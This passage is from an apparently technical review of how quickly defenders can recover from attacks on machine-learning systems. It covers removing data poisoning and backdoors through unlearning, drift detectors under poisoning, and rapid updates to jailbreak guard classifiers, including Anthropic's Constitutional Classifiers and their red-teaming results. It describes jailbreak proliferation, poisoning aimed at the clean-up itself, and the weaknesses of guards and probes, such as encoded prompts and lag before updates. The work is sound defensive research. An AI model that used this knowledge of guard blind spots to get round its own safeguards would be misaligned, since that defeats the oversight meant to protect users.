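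| ImageNet photographs | 1,281,167 | 39 | 1.36 | 1.2 | 19.45 |
| Subset of ImageNet | 128,545 | 4 | 8.01 | 5.4 | 16.7 |

About 0.003% of the records were deleted in each case, so the larger datasets had more deletions spread over the same 20 shards. This is the main reason the speed-ups differ.

Bourtoule and colleagues measure retraining by the number of records processed, not by hours, after checking on one workstation that training time is proportional to that number. In the invented mail filter example, retraining took four of the window's 144 hours, so a 4.63-fold speed-up would save about three hours. The same speed-up would matter more for a model that takes days to train.

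The accuracy losses come from training each model on only a twentieth of the data. On ImageNet, where an answer counts as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses, a single model was correct 92.9% of the time. Sharding with a simple vote lowered this by 16.1 points on average. Averaging the models' confidence instead reduced the loss to 11.8 points. Even on the simpler tasks, using more than 20 shards lowered accuracy by over five points.

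Starting from a model already trained on public data considerably reduces the accuracy lost to sharding. When Bourtoule and colleagues adapted an ImageNet model to small photographs in 100 categories, using ten shards lowered ordinary accuracy by about four percentage points and top-five accuracy by less than one. However, all the shards would then share the pretrained model, so retraining one of them would not remove the effects of any poison in the public data.

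Storage is a smaller problem. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, the owner keeps 1,000 saved models. If each model is 100 megabytes, storing them all takes 100 gigabytes, which would cost roughly $2 to $6 a month at the cloud prices cited in the paper. Running 20 models on every input could cost a busy service far more.

### When the defender finds only some of the poison

For a deletion request, the company knows which records to remove. After a poisoning attack, the defender may find only some of the poisoned records. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues show in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) that even full retraining can then fail. In one test, they planted a backdoor in an image classifier, with a small white pattern as the trigger. In another, they swapped labels between two categories, such as cats and dogs.

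When 1% of the training data was bad, deleting 80% of the bad records and retraining from scratch was not enough to undo the harm. In a set of 50,000 images, 100 bad ones would remain. Goel and colleagues include SISA among the methods with this weakness. The weakness is worse for SISA in one respect, because the defender never retrains a shard in which she has found no poison, even if it contains some.

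Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the parameters that matter most to the known bad records, did better against the backdoor. It removed the backdoor when the defender had found only 10% of the poison. But it failed completely on the swapped labels and noticeably reduced overall accuracy. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved how the method handles backdoors, reducing the average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41%.

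A defender can also use a successful attack to trace the poisoned records. *Using Influence Functions to Unlearn Poisons* starts with an input that the model misclassifies because of the attack and estimates how much each training record influenced that result. It then transforms the input and repeats the estimate. The influence of poisoned records drops sharply, while that of clean records does not consistently change. Retraining without the suspicious records worked against three kinds of image poisoning. With SISA, the defender could retrain only the shards that contain those records. She would still need one confirmed attack, so she can't start tracing until the detection delay is over.

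### Quicker fixes that avoid retraining

Many newer unlearning methods adjust the finished model instead of retraining it. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight of them on image classifiers and language models. Each method was given all the poisoned records, which is easier than a real clean-up, but none removed the effects of every attack. The January 2026 revision still concludes that these methods offer little benefit over retraining. *MUBox* (2025) reports that results varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack, even when the owner had identified all the poison.

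In an experiment in *Causal Unlearning in Collaborative Optimization* (2026), several participants trained a shared model, and one of them planted a backdoor. The experiment shows how much of a backdoor a fast fix can leave in place.

| Response | Time | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 84.4% |
| Fast unlearning | 4.3 seconds | 71.4% |
| Full removal | 1,868 seconds | 9.6% |

The paper recommends applying the fast method first and retraining afterwards. If attackers submitted 1,000 inputs during the 31 minutes that full removal takes, about 714 would succeed with the fast fix in place, compared with 844 without it. A defender who measured only the time to the first update would greatly overstate this small improvement.

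Some recent results are better. In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) consider model owners who no longer have the original training data. The owner collects a small set of examples with the same kind of corruption and uses them to calculate a correction to the model's parameters. This nearly eliminated backdoors and recovered much of the accuracy lost to wrong labels. But backdoors may be unusually easy to remove. *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* (2026) points out that a backdoor's trigger pattern usually has nothing to do with the rest of the data, so removing a backdoor does not show that a method works in general.

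Attackers can also exploit the clean-up. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes poison that slows some approximate unlearning methods, and *Hidden Poison* describes poison that stays inactive until the owner deletes some of the attacker's records. According to *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025), unlearning can strengthen a backdoor. Defenders therefore need to test a cleaned model before deploying it, which adds to recovery time.

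### When poisoning looks like real change

Many systems wait for an alarm from a drift detector, then train a replacement classifier on recent data. If the detector mistakes poisoning for a real change in the data, fast retraining makes the attack work sooner.

Suppose a mail filter has learned from 100,000 messages and an attacker submits 250 poisoned ones. If the owner retrains on everything, the poisoned messages make up about 0.25% of the data. If a drift alarm makes the system train a replacement on only the latest 500 messages, they could make up half. Deploying the replacement faster discards a working filter sooner and leaves less time for anyone to notice the poisoning. Checking labels may not help, because the poisoned samples in the study by Yudin and colleagues have correct labels.

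*Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of poisoning in data streams. In instance-based poisoning, the attacker inserts individual records with wrong labels or altered features, which can slow adaptation to a real change or make the classifier fit noise. In concept-based poisoning, the attacker inserts records that form a consistent group. A group that resembles a genuine new pattern can trigger unnecessary retraining, while one that imitates old data can hide a real change and delay needed retraining.

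### A drift detector that tries to ignore poison

Their detector is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to compress records and reconstruct them. One layer holds a record's features, another holds its label, and a hidden layer connects the two. For a record with features x and label y, the reconstruction error is

R = √(Σ(x_i − x̃_i)² + Σ(y_k − ỹ_k)²)

where x̃ and ỹ are the reconstructed values. If the network has learned that messages full of links are spam, a batch of such messages labelled harmless will produce a large error.

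The detector averages the error over batches of 25 to 100 records and calculates whether the average is rising or falling. A statistical test then checks whether the earlier trend helps predict the next one. If it doesn't, the detector signals drift. The network keeps training on new batches, which lets it adapt to gradual changes but also exposes it to poisoned data.

Korycki and Krawczyk add two protections. The first limits the effect that records with extreme errors can have on the network in one update. The second models the noise in each feature and switches off the inputs that appear corrupted, so the network doesn't learn from them.

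Legitimate new data can also look extreme at first. The approach assumes that real change persists and grows, while poison comes in bursts and makes up a small part of the stream. An attacker who supplied poison steadily could violate that assumption.

The experiments used 12 streams, half of them artificial, with one million to 9.6 million records each. For instance-based poisoning, Korycki and Krawczyk changed the labels of 5% to 25% of records at random. For concept-based poisoning, they inserted 10 to 100 artificial groups of 250 records. They compared their detector with five standard ones, using the same type of classifier throughout.

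The new detector ranked first on every stream for both kinds of poisoning. Its classifier's performance did not decline sharply even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Under concept-based poisoning, the classifiers paired with the standard detectors eventually did worse than random guessing.

The table shows scores for a stream of network intrusions, with higher scores treated as better.

| Poisoning | Records with labels | Best standard detector | New detector |
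|---|---|---|---|
| Instance-based | All | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Instance-based | 5% to 30% | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Concept-based | All | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Concept-based | 5% to 30% | 0.28 | 0.68 |

The scores are hard to interpret beyond their ranking. The paper calls the measure "relative loss of robustness" and defines it as the share of performance lost to poisoning, which would make lower scores better. Also, with five levels of poisoning, the printed formula can't give a value above 0.2, yet the reported scores reach 0.95.

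The two protections account for most of the advantage. On the same stream, the detector without them averaged 0.61 for instance-based poisoning and 0.26 for concept-based poisoning across full and partial labelling. With both, it averaged 0.79 and 0.72. Limiting extreme records helped more against instance-based poisoning, and switching off suspicious inputs helped more against concept-based poisoning.

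Random wrong labels are a weak substitute for an attacker who knows how the detector works. The experiments measured the classifier's accuracy and its loss under poisoning, neither of which shows how many records arrived before a correct alarm. A detector that ignores suspicious data might respond more slowly to a real attack. Late labels would also delay the alarm, because the detector needs them to calculate its error.

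### Separating poison from new software

Yudin and colleagues tried to distinguish poisoned samples from new but genuine ones. An existing poison detector had an error rate of 32% on familiar traffic and 72% on Gmail traffic, which they had left out of training. A defender who relied on it might discard the new data she needed for retraining.

Their alternative replaces some of a sample's most important features with values from other samples and measures how much the classifier's malware score changes. If this damages the hidden pattern, a poisoned sample should stop looking harmless. In one test with 100 features replaced, the score changed by an average of about 225% for poisoned samples, 150% for the unfamiliar Gmail traffic and 25% to 75% for familiar traffic. In another test, poisoned samples still stood out, but new malicious traffic looked much like familiar traffic.

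The results are described as preliminary. The method works only after the classifier has learned the hidden pattern, so it probably could not keep the first poisoned batch out of retraining. It could help a defender notice the attack later, but she would still have to find the poisoned training records before sharding could speed up their removal.

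## Rapid response: updating a chatbot's input filter from a few jailbreaks

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make the model answer anyway. Many services add a guard classifier, a separate model that checks each prompt before it reaches the chatbot or each answer before it reaches the user. A guard is usually much smaller than the chatbot, so its owner can retrain it more often. It can still miss jailbreaks that differ from those in its training data.

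Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, assume that some jailbreaks will always succeed, noting that attackers have publicly broken even strong defences within hours of release. They propose that the owner watch for new jailbreaks and, after seeing a few, update the guard to block the whole class. Their benchmark, RapidResponseBench, compares ways of updating the guard.

### From one jailbreak to a thousand variants

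A guard trained on a single jailbreak might learn to block its exact wording, or the crime it asks about, and miss the next prompt that uses the same trick. To avoid this, Peng and colleagues use jailbreak proliferation, in which a language model reads an observed jailbreak, summarises its strategy, and writes a new prompt that applies the strategy to a different harmful request. They generated 1,000 variants for each strategy, spread over many requests, so that the strategy was the main thing the variants had in common.

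The owner can prepare almost everything before an attack. She needs a generator that will write harmful prompts despite its safety training, a list of harmful requests, a stock of harmless prompts, and a guard whose parameters she can change. She also has to decide how many harmless prompts the system may refuse.

When a jailbreak appears, the owner generates the variants, mixes them with an equal number of harmless prompts, and fine-tunes the guard once on the mixture. The guard estimates the probability that each prompt is an attack. As with trapdoors and Neo, the owner uses known harmless inputs to set the threshold for blocking, in this case so that the system refuses them as often as it did before. Any drop in successful attacks should then come from better recognition, because blocking more of everything would raise the refusal rate on harmless inputs.

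The generator sometimes produces harmless variants of a jailbreak. One was a question about how to build an emergency warning device from household items. Including variants like this in the training data trains the guard to block harmless questions.

### Five ways to update

Peng and colleagues compared guard fine-tuning with four other responses, all using the generated variants.

| Response | What the owner updates | Results on altered attacks |
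|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | The guard's parameters | Best of the five |
| Regular expressions | A list of text patterns that a language model writes and checks against harmless prompts | Much worse than on the original attacks |
| Embeddings | A simple classifier that reads a numerical summary of each prompt | Much worse than on the original attacks |
| Few-shot guard | A store of known attacks, from which the guard sees the five most similar to each new prompt | Smaller drop |
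| Defence prompt | Reminders about ethical rules, added to the user's prompt before the chatbot reads it | Sometimes better than on the original attacks |

The same guard, Llama Guard 2, protected the chatbots GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The attacks came from six published strategies, each applied to 100 harmful requests. In-distribution tests used the observed strategies on new requests. Out-of-distribution tests used an unseen variant of each strategy to imitate attackers who modify a blocked jailbreak.

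With one example of each strategy, guard fine-tuning and regular expressions each cut the success rate of in-distribution attacks more than 15-fold. Success rates generally fell further with more examples. The success rates of the altered attacks also fell, though usually by less. Regular expressions are easy to write and add, but they depend on wording that an attacker can change.

All five responses made the system refuse more of the harmless prompts in WildChat, a collection of real questions to a chatbot. Guard fine-tuning increased refusals least, but it had an advantage because its training used harmless prompts from WildChat, which the original guard had probably never seen. A chatbot's owner could likewise train on her own users' prompts, but refusals might increase more for a new product whose users ask different things from those in the training prompts.

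### What the factors of 240 and 15 mean

After one example of each strategy, guard fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% in distribution and 93.6% out of distribution. These are reductions by factors of 250 and about 16, consistent with the headline claims of more than 240 and more than 15.

The larger factor, 240, depends on very few successful attacks. Peng and colleagues used 17 of the 18 combinations of six strategies and three chatbots, leaving out one that never worked. With 100 requests for each combination, there were 1,700 attempts. Even if every attempt had succeeded before the update, a factor of 240 would leave only about seven successes, and a few more or fewer would change the factor a lot.

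The factor of 15 is the more useful figure because attackers do alter their prompts. As with Neo, repeated attempts still raise the chance that one succeeds. If an update cut an altered jailbreak's success rate from 40% to 2.7%, someone who tried it on 50 different requests would have about a 74% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, assuming independent attempts.

"One example" also means one from each of the six strategies, all used in a single update with 5,000 to 6,000 variants. The test did not cover six separate updates, which might make the guard forget earlier attacks, as Dai and colleagues' image classifiers did.

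Peng and colleagues also changed the number of variants and the quality of the generator, again with one observed example per strategy. With guard fine-tuning, the attack success rate over both kinds of test fell from 12% when they repeated the original example instead of generating variants to about 1.3% with 1,000 variants. Over the same range, the attack success rate roughly halved with regular expressions and with embeddings, but barely fell with the defence prompt. Replacing the weakest generator, which had 8 billion parameters, with the strongest reduced successful attacks on the fine-tuned guard by about 40%, though not every step up in quality helped. The other methods gained little from better generators.

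More variants cost only computing time, whereas waiting for more real examples lengthens the exploitable window.

### How long before anyone notices

The benchmark starts when the owner already has a confirmed jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assume the owner can recognise harmful answers after sending them, perhaps with a slower model or human reviewers. They do not measure how long either this or the update takes. They suggest monitoring, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and procedures for testing and releasing updates quickly.

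Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes such a system in use, with guards trained from written rules. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, looks for jailbreaks by running slower, more powerful classifiers on past conversations, paying outsiders up to $26,000 for a reported jailbreak, and hiring firms to watch public forums and black markets. Adjusting the guards "can often be done in 1-10 days", but attacks that reveal a fundamental weakness may take weeks or months to address. The report gives no figure for how long attacks go undetected.

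Whether ten days is fast enough depends on what the attacker wants. Peng and colleagues expect rapid response to work best where single failures do little harm. Anthropic assumes that a non-expert seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a ten-day repair could interrupt the project. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker if a little guidance is enough.

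An owner could also limit the damage while preparing an update. In a 2026 post about its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes an adjustable "safety margin" of mostly harmless cybersecurity requests that its classifiers block as a precaution. Widening this margin after a jailbreak might stop some attacks immediately but would cause more false positives, and Anthropic doesn't report using it that way.

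Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, studied both updating a detector and noticing new attacks, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. They then retrained it every week on its own answers, without further human labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the unchanged detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks. Weekly retraining raised this to 99.7%, and having people label every prompt would not have raised it further.

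This result is surprisingly good, given that Minnei and colleagues found self-labelling alone worse than no updates for malware. The jailbreaks in this collection changed slowly, so the detector could usually label the next week's prompts correctly. It also needed enough human labels to start with. When Piet and colleagues gave it only one week of them and retrained it monthly, it did almost no better than a fixed detector.

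Self-labelling can't help with attacks that the detector doesn't recognise at all. For these, Piet and colleagues designed active monitoring, which tests a prompt's effect on the chatbot. If the chatbot gives a harmful answer, a language model separates the suspected jailbreak from the request it carries. The monitor then combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests and counts the kinds of harm in the answers. If there are at least five, the jailbreak works in general and the first harmful answer wasn't an accident.

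Piet and colleagues tried this on two automated attacks missing from the collection. Among the prompts that produced harmful answers, the monitor caught 51% from one attack and 79% from the other, compared with 10% and 14% for the self-training detector. A monitor that catches half of the successful uses of a popular jailbreak should detect it after a few such uses. But the study can't show how many days that would take, because for most of its jailbreaks, the researchers estimated dates from votes on a website and treated the most popular day as the first, ignoring any earlier use.

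### Guards that flag and learn on their own

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, combine the alarm and the update in one small guard with 137 million parameters. During training, the guard learns to separate ordinary prompts, both safe and unsafe, from a collection of jailbreaks that stand for unfamiliar inputs. In use, it turns each prompt x into a list of numbers f(x) and calculates its distance from the average safe prompt and the average unsafe one:

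d_c(x) = √((f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c))

Here μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ describes how the numbers usually vary together. Differences count more in directions where ordinary prompts vary little. The guard flags a prompt as out-of-distribution if the smaller of its two distances exceeds a threshold that 99% of training prompts fall below. It then fine-tunes a small set of added parameters on the flagged prompt.

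The detector flagged 95.5% of the jailbreak prompts in a test covering ten kinds of jailbreak, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. The second figure is high partly because half of the test prompts were jailbreaks. It implies that the detector also flagged about 3.5% of ordinary prompts. On a service with 10,000 prompts a day, ten of them jailbreaks, it would flag about 350 ordinary prompts and nine or ten jailbreaks, and someone would have to separate the two groups before the guard was trained on them.

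AdaptiveGuard reached its best detection rate on a new attack after a median of two update steps, each using one prompt, while Llama Guard needed four. At 0.6 seconds a step, AdaptiveGuard took 1.2 seconds to adapt to the median attack and 23 seconds (38 steps) to adapt to the slowest. It took longest on attacks that disguised the text by encoding or translation, and its detection rate for these sometimes levelled off at a lower value.

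The guard's f-measure on ordinary prompts stayed at about 0.85, changing by at most 0.004 during the updates, whereas updating all its parameters resulted in an f-measure of 0.80. Yang and colleagues also trained one guard on all ten attacks in turn, and it blocked every test prompt of each attack. However, they apparently tested each attack right after the guard had learned it, so the result is little evidence of whether the guard forgot earlier ones.

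A more serious gap is that the updates used only jailbreaks the detector had correctly flagged, with no false alarms and no harmless prompts in the same unusual form. A guard could score perfectly by learning to block all encoded text, and the test on ordinary prompts would not reveal it. Peng and colleagues reduced this risk by training on as many harmless prompts as attacks, but their update would take longer. One pass over 12,000 prompts would take about seven hours at the two seconds per prompt that Yang and colleagues measured for a guard of similar size, though processing prompts in batches would probably shorten this.

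*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) updates a searchable store of known attacks without changing the guard's parameters. One agent compares each prompt with the store and with summaries of published attack strategies. A second agent checks the chatbot's answer, and if it finds a jailbreak that the first agent missed, the system adds the prompt to the store. The store resembles the lists of known bad items that Kantchelian and colleagues added to their malware detector, except that its search also finds prompts with similar meaning.

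When the system started with an empty store and no outside material, its detection rate on prompts rose from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 attack prompts. It learned to detect attacks built from a fixed template after a few examples, but did much worse on attacks that another language model had rewritten, because these vary more. With a full store, it detected 93% to 94% of attacks overall and wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts.

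The store can grow from experience only when the second agent flags something. In a test on jailbreaks known to have worked, that agent caught 15.9% of the ones the first had missed, so about five in six of those would have added nothing to the store. The system also saves retraining time but takes longer to check each prompt, at 6.8 seconds compared with 0.01 seconds for AdaptiveGuard.

*Test-Time Immunization* (2025) describes a related design, which stores detected jailbreaks together with refusals and retrains its detector on them during use.

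### An update cycle timed in production

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* how many hours each part of an update took at the technology company Sangfor. Since April 2026, their system has updated the company's commercial guard, a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

| Step | Hours |
|---|---|
| Staff confirm the threat and prepare examples | 2 |
| Language models write about 4,000 training prompts | 5 |
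| The system checks the prompts and selects the most useful | 3 |
| The guard trains on eight processors | 6 |

An update takes 16 hours in total, or 24 if it needs a further stage of training, as two of the six in the study did. Sangfor's staff had previously taken 40 to 90 hours per threat. Ming and colleagues put the new time at about a fifth of the old, but replacing a 40-hour update with a 24-hour one would save only 40%.

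The system extends proliferation in two ways. It generates harmless prompts that closely resemble the attacks, to train the guard to tell the two apart. It also keeps every prompt that the current guard misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, and drops many of the easy ones. After one update, the share of harmless role-play prompts that the guard wrongly blocked fell from 67% to 1.7%.

The next table gives f-measures for three new kinds of jailbreak and three new kinds of harmful content, in the order in which the guard learned them. The last column gives the scores for AdaptiveGuard, which Ming and colleagues tested on the same prompts.

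| New threat | Before any update | After its own update | After all six updates | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| False claims about territory | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Help with gambling | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Role-play | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
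| Mathematical notation | 0.58 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The updates erased very little of what the guard had already learned, because each one trains a fresh copy on all the data collected so far. On six public tests of general safety, the guard's final score was never more than 0.003 below its starting score.

AdaptiveGuard's detector did far worse here than in its designers' tests. It flagged none of the prompts for the two kinds of misinformation, which look like ordinary text, and only 20% to 60% of those for the other four threats. Ming and colleagues still trained it on all the prompts for those four, so its scores in the table are better than they would have been if it had trained only on the prompts it flagged. Flagging unfamiliar prompts therefore seems to work for jailbreaks with a strange form but poorly for new subjects in plain language. Herzog and colleagues found the same weakness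 in malware detectors, which missed malicious apps that resembled harmless ones.

Between April and June 2026, Sangfor's system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. Staff took over the other, an attack in a language with little training data, after the system failed twice. Sangfor tested the guard mostly on its own customers' traffic. The tests covered only single exchanges, so the results may not carry over to jailbreaks spread over a long conversation.

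The 16 hours start once staff have the evidence, which includes at least 30 examples. To find new subjects, the system looks for groups of at least 30 unfamiliar conversations. If a threat appears in three conversations a day, collecting 30 takes ten days, and the 16 hours are about 6% of the total time. If it appears in 300 a day, collecting 30 takes less than three hours, and the update takes up most of the total time. Staff can also learn about jailbreaks from customers, forums or research papers, sometimes before anyone uses them on the service.

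### Attackers who know about the updates

Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who learn how a rapid response system works may design jailbreaks around it, but they didn't test this. They prepared the altered attacks in advance, so no attacker probed the updated guard. Piet and colleagues likewise assume that attackers don't know about the detector. Chang and colleagues did try rewording jailbreaks to look less like the stored ones. More of the reworded jailbreaks got past the store, but the comparison with published strategies caught enough that overall detection improved. This is encouraging, but they tested only simple rewording.

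An attacker can also target the update itself. *Rapid Poison* (2026) presents poisoning attacks on rapid response and points out that proliferation, which turns a few observed jailbreaks into a large training set, also multiplies the influence of a corrupted example. If the owner fully automates the process to save time, nobody is there to catch such an example. For this reason, Ming and colleagues keep a person at the start of every update, and that person's work accounts for most of the two hours of staff time.

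## Constitutional Classifiers: training data regenerated from written rules

Anthropic trains its jailbreak classifiers mostly on examples that language models write from a list of rules. It can therefore produce training data for a threat before anyone has tried it, whereas a classifier trained on observed jailbreaks can improve only after someone has used one. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the method and argues that it lets classifiers adapt quickly, because developers can change a rule and regenerate the training data.

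### From a list of rules to two classifiers

The list, which they call a constitution, names categories of permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

A language model never trained to refuse requests writes questions for every category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model removes any refusals. Software makes varied copies of the questions and answers by translating them, rephrasing them and applying known jailbreak styles. Another model writes new attacks based on descriptions of known jailbreak techniques. Contractors supply ordinary harmless questions so that the classifiers learn what to let through.

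Anthropic fine-tunes two language models on this material. The input classifier reads the user's prompt. The output classifier reads the chatbot's answer while the chatbot is still writing it, and can stop it partway. For each answer, training the output classifier minimises

λ·ℓ_next + Σ ℓ(y, p_k)

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and p_k is the probability of harm the classifier gives after the first k tokens (words or parts of words). ℓ is the ordinary classification loss, summed over every position in the answer. ℓ_next is the loss for predicting the next token, which helps stabilise what the model has learned about language, and λ sets its weight.

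As training goes on, p_k gradually changes from the classifier's current estimate to its highest estimate so far. If the estimates after three successive tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3, the value at the third token ends up as 0.7. This matches actual use, where a service that stopped an answer at 0.7 can't undo that decision.

### What happens when the owner edits a rule

Suppose a bookshop's chatbot has written rules that forbid revealing a novel's ending but permit describing its plot in general terms. A language model writes 500 questions for each of these two categories, and software turns each question into four versions, which gives 4,000 labelled examples.

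The shop then starts selling films, and customers complain that the guard blocks questions about how historical wars ended. The owner adds film endings to the forbidden list and historical events to the permitted one. The same software generates another 4,000 examples and labels each one according to the rule used to generate it, so she has collected no customer messages and labelled nothing by hand. She still has to check the examples, then retrain, test and deploy the guard.

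This works well for new subjects but less directly for new techniques, so Anthropic's claim that the constitution can "rapidly be adapted to cover novel attacks" applies better to the former. If a customer gets a novel's ending past the guard by asking in an unusual way, the list already forbids the answer, so the owner has no rule to change. She has to add the technique to the variations, or generate variants of the observed jailbreak as in rapid response.

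Sharma and colleagues say that they adapted their classifiers quickly, without collecting data by hand, whenever they noticed a weakness during development, but they don't report how long this took.

### Red teaming the prototype

Anthropic tested a prototype by red teaming, inviting people to attack it to find its weaknesses. The prototype protected the chatbot Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for one that worked on ten chosen questions.

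Of the 405 people invited, about 183 actively participated. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's headline figure of over 3,000 hours reflects the low end of that interval. None of the 113 submitted reports had all ten answers with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's. The most successful participant got six answers with detail similar to an unguarded model's, across all their reports.

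In a random sample of the participants' prompts, about 14% of attacks succeeded against the chatbot's own safety training. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. A guard with such a high refusal rate will block many attacks even if it can't distinguish them from ordinary traffic, so these results are weak evidence about a guard that refuses few enough ordinary requests to be deployed.

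One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending text for a while after the classifier had flagged it. Retraining the classifier, however quickly, would not have fixed this.

### The improved version

Anthropic then trained classifiers to block only information about chemical weapons, using a smaller model and a much longer list of permitted content. It tested them on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. Sharma and colleagues chose the blocking thresholds partly by how well they worked on their jailbreak collection, so the 4.4% figure may be slightly too low.

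The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations. This increase was not statistically significant. Running the classifiers increased computation by 23.7%.

The rate of false refusals depends on how much the rules cover. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader subject, the false positive rate on real traffic was about 1.74%. Even with the narrower rules, the increase in refusals was more noticeable on harmless chemistry questions. An owner who adds a rule for each new threat can therefore expect more false positives, unless she also describes related harmless content in detail.

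### A public challenge with fixed classifiers

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to make a guarded chatbot answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 exchanges. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline.

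Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report estimates that the four needed about 50 hours each on average, and that none took less than 33. It also warns that the classifiers in Anthropic's products are smaller and designed to produce fewer false positives than the ones in the challenge, so they may be easier to beat.

Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged throughout the challenge, which therefore measured δ_P, the attacker's effort, but not the defender's recovery. If Anthropic had tried to repair the classifiers after the first success on day six, the challenge could have measured the exploitable window.

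### The 2026 version: whole exchanges and activation probes

An answer that looks harmless by itself may be harmful as a reply to a particular question. The 2025 classifiers evaluated prompts and answers separately, and further red teaming found attacks that exploited this. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it.

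Checking all traffic with one capable model took 50% more computation than using the older pair of classifiers. To reduce this, a classifier that needs less computation checks all traffic first and passes suspicious exchanges to the more accurate one. A false alarm at the first stage uses some computing time but doesn't make the system refuse anything, so the first stage can flag more exchanges than necessary.

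The final version uses a probe as its first stage. A probe is a very small classifier that reads the chatbot's own activations, which the chatbot has to calculate anyway in order to answer. After token t, the probe estimates the probability of harm as

p_t = σ(w·a_t + b)

where a_t is the list of activations, w and b are learned, and σ turns a score into a probability. For an example model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, or some 21,000 times as many.

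They changed the training in two ways. They average the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word doesn't trigger an alarm. They also give each position in an exchange a weight proportional to e^z, where z is the averaged score at that position. If the scores at three positions are −2, 0 and 2, the weights are about 2%, 12% and 87%. A harmful answer often starts with harmless text, and this weighting lets the probe score that text as harmless. It also heavily penalises a confident alarm in a harmless exchange.

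When the probe flags a conversation, a separate exchange classifier examines it, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weight. The table compares the four designs. A high-risk success is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Guard's computation, 2025-style pair = 100 | High-risk successes in red teaming | Real traffic refused |
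|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final design uses about a fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier. According to Anthropic, it adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run the chatbot.

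The evidence for fewer refusals is weaker than Anthropic's comparison suggests. Anthropic compares the final design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the original paper, but the older design's rate was only 0.073% in the newer study, and the two intermediate designs had lower rates than the final one. The final figure comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the guard ran in shadow mode, which normally means that a system evaluates real inputs without acting on them.

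The improvement in robustness is also uncertain. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final design and found no universal jailbreak. But at the older pair's success rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four high-risk successes on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also mention that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design in the table, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

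Guards that use less compute could help during an attack. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. An owner who had just learned of a new jailbreak could lower the probe's threshold so that it passed on twice as much, and the guard would still use only about a quarter as much compute as the third design. This would stop only attacks that the second stage could recognise. Cunningham and colleagues don't report trying it.

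Probes may also be easier to retrain. The one tested needed only about a quarter of the training data, and did about equally well with labels taken directly from the written-rule process as with labels from a larger classifier. But a probe fits the activations of one particular chatbot, so a company that runs several models would have to train and check a new probe for each one, whereas a separate classifier can guard them all.

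### Published times for updates and repairs

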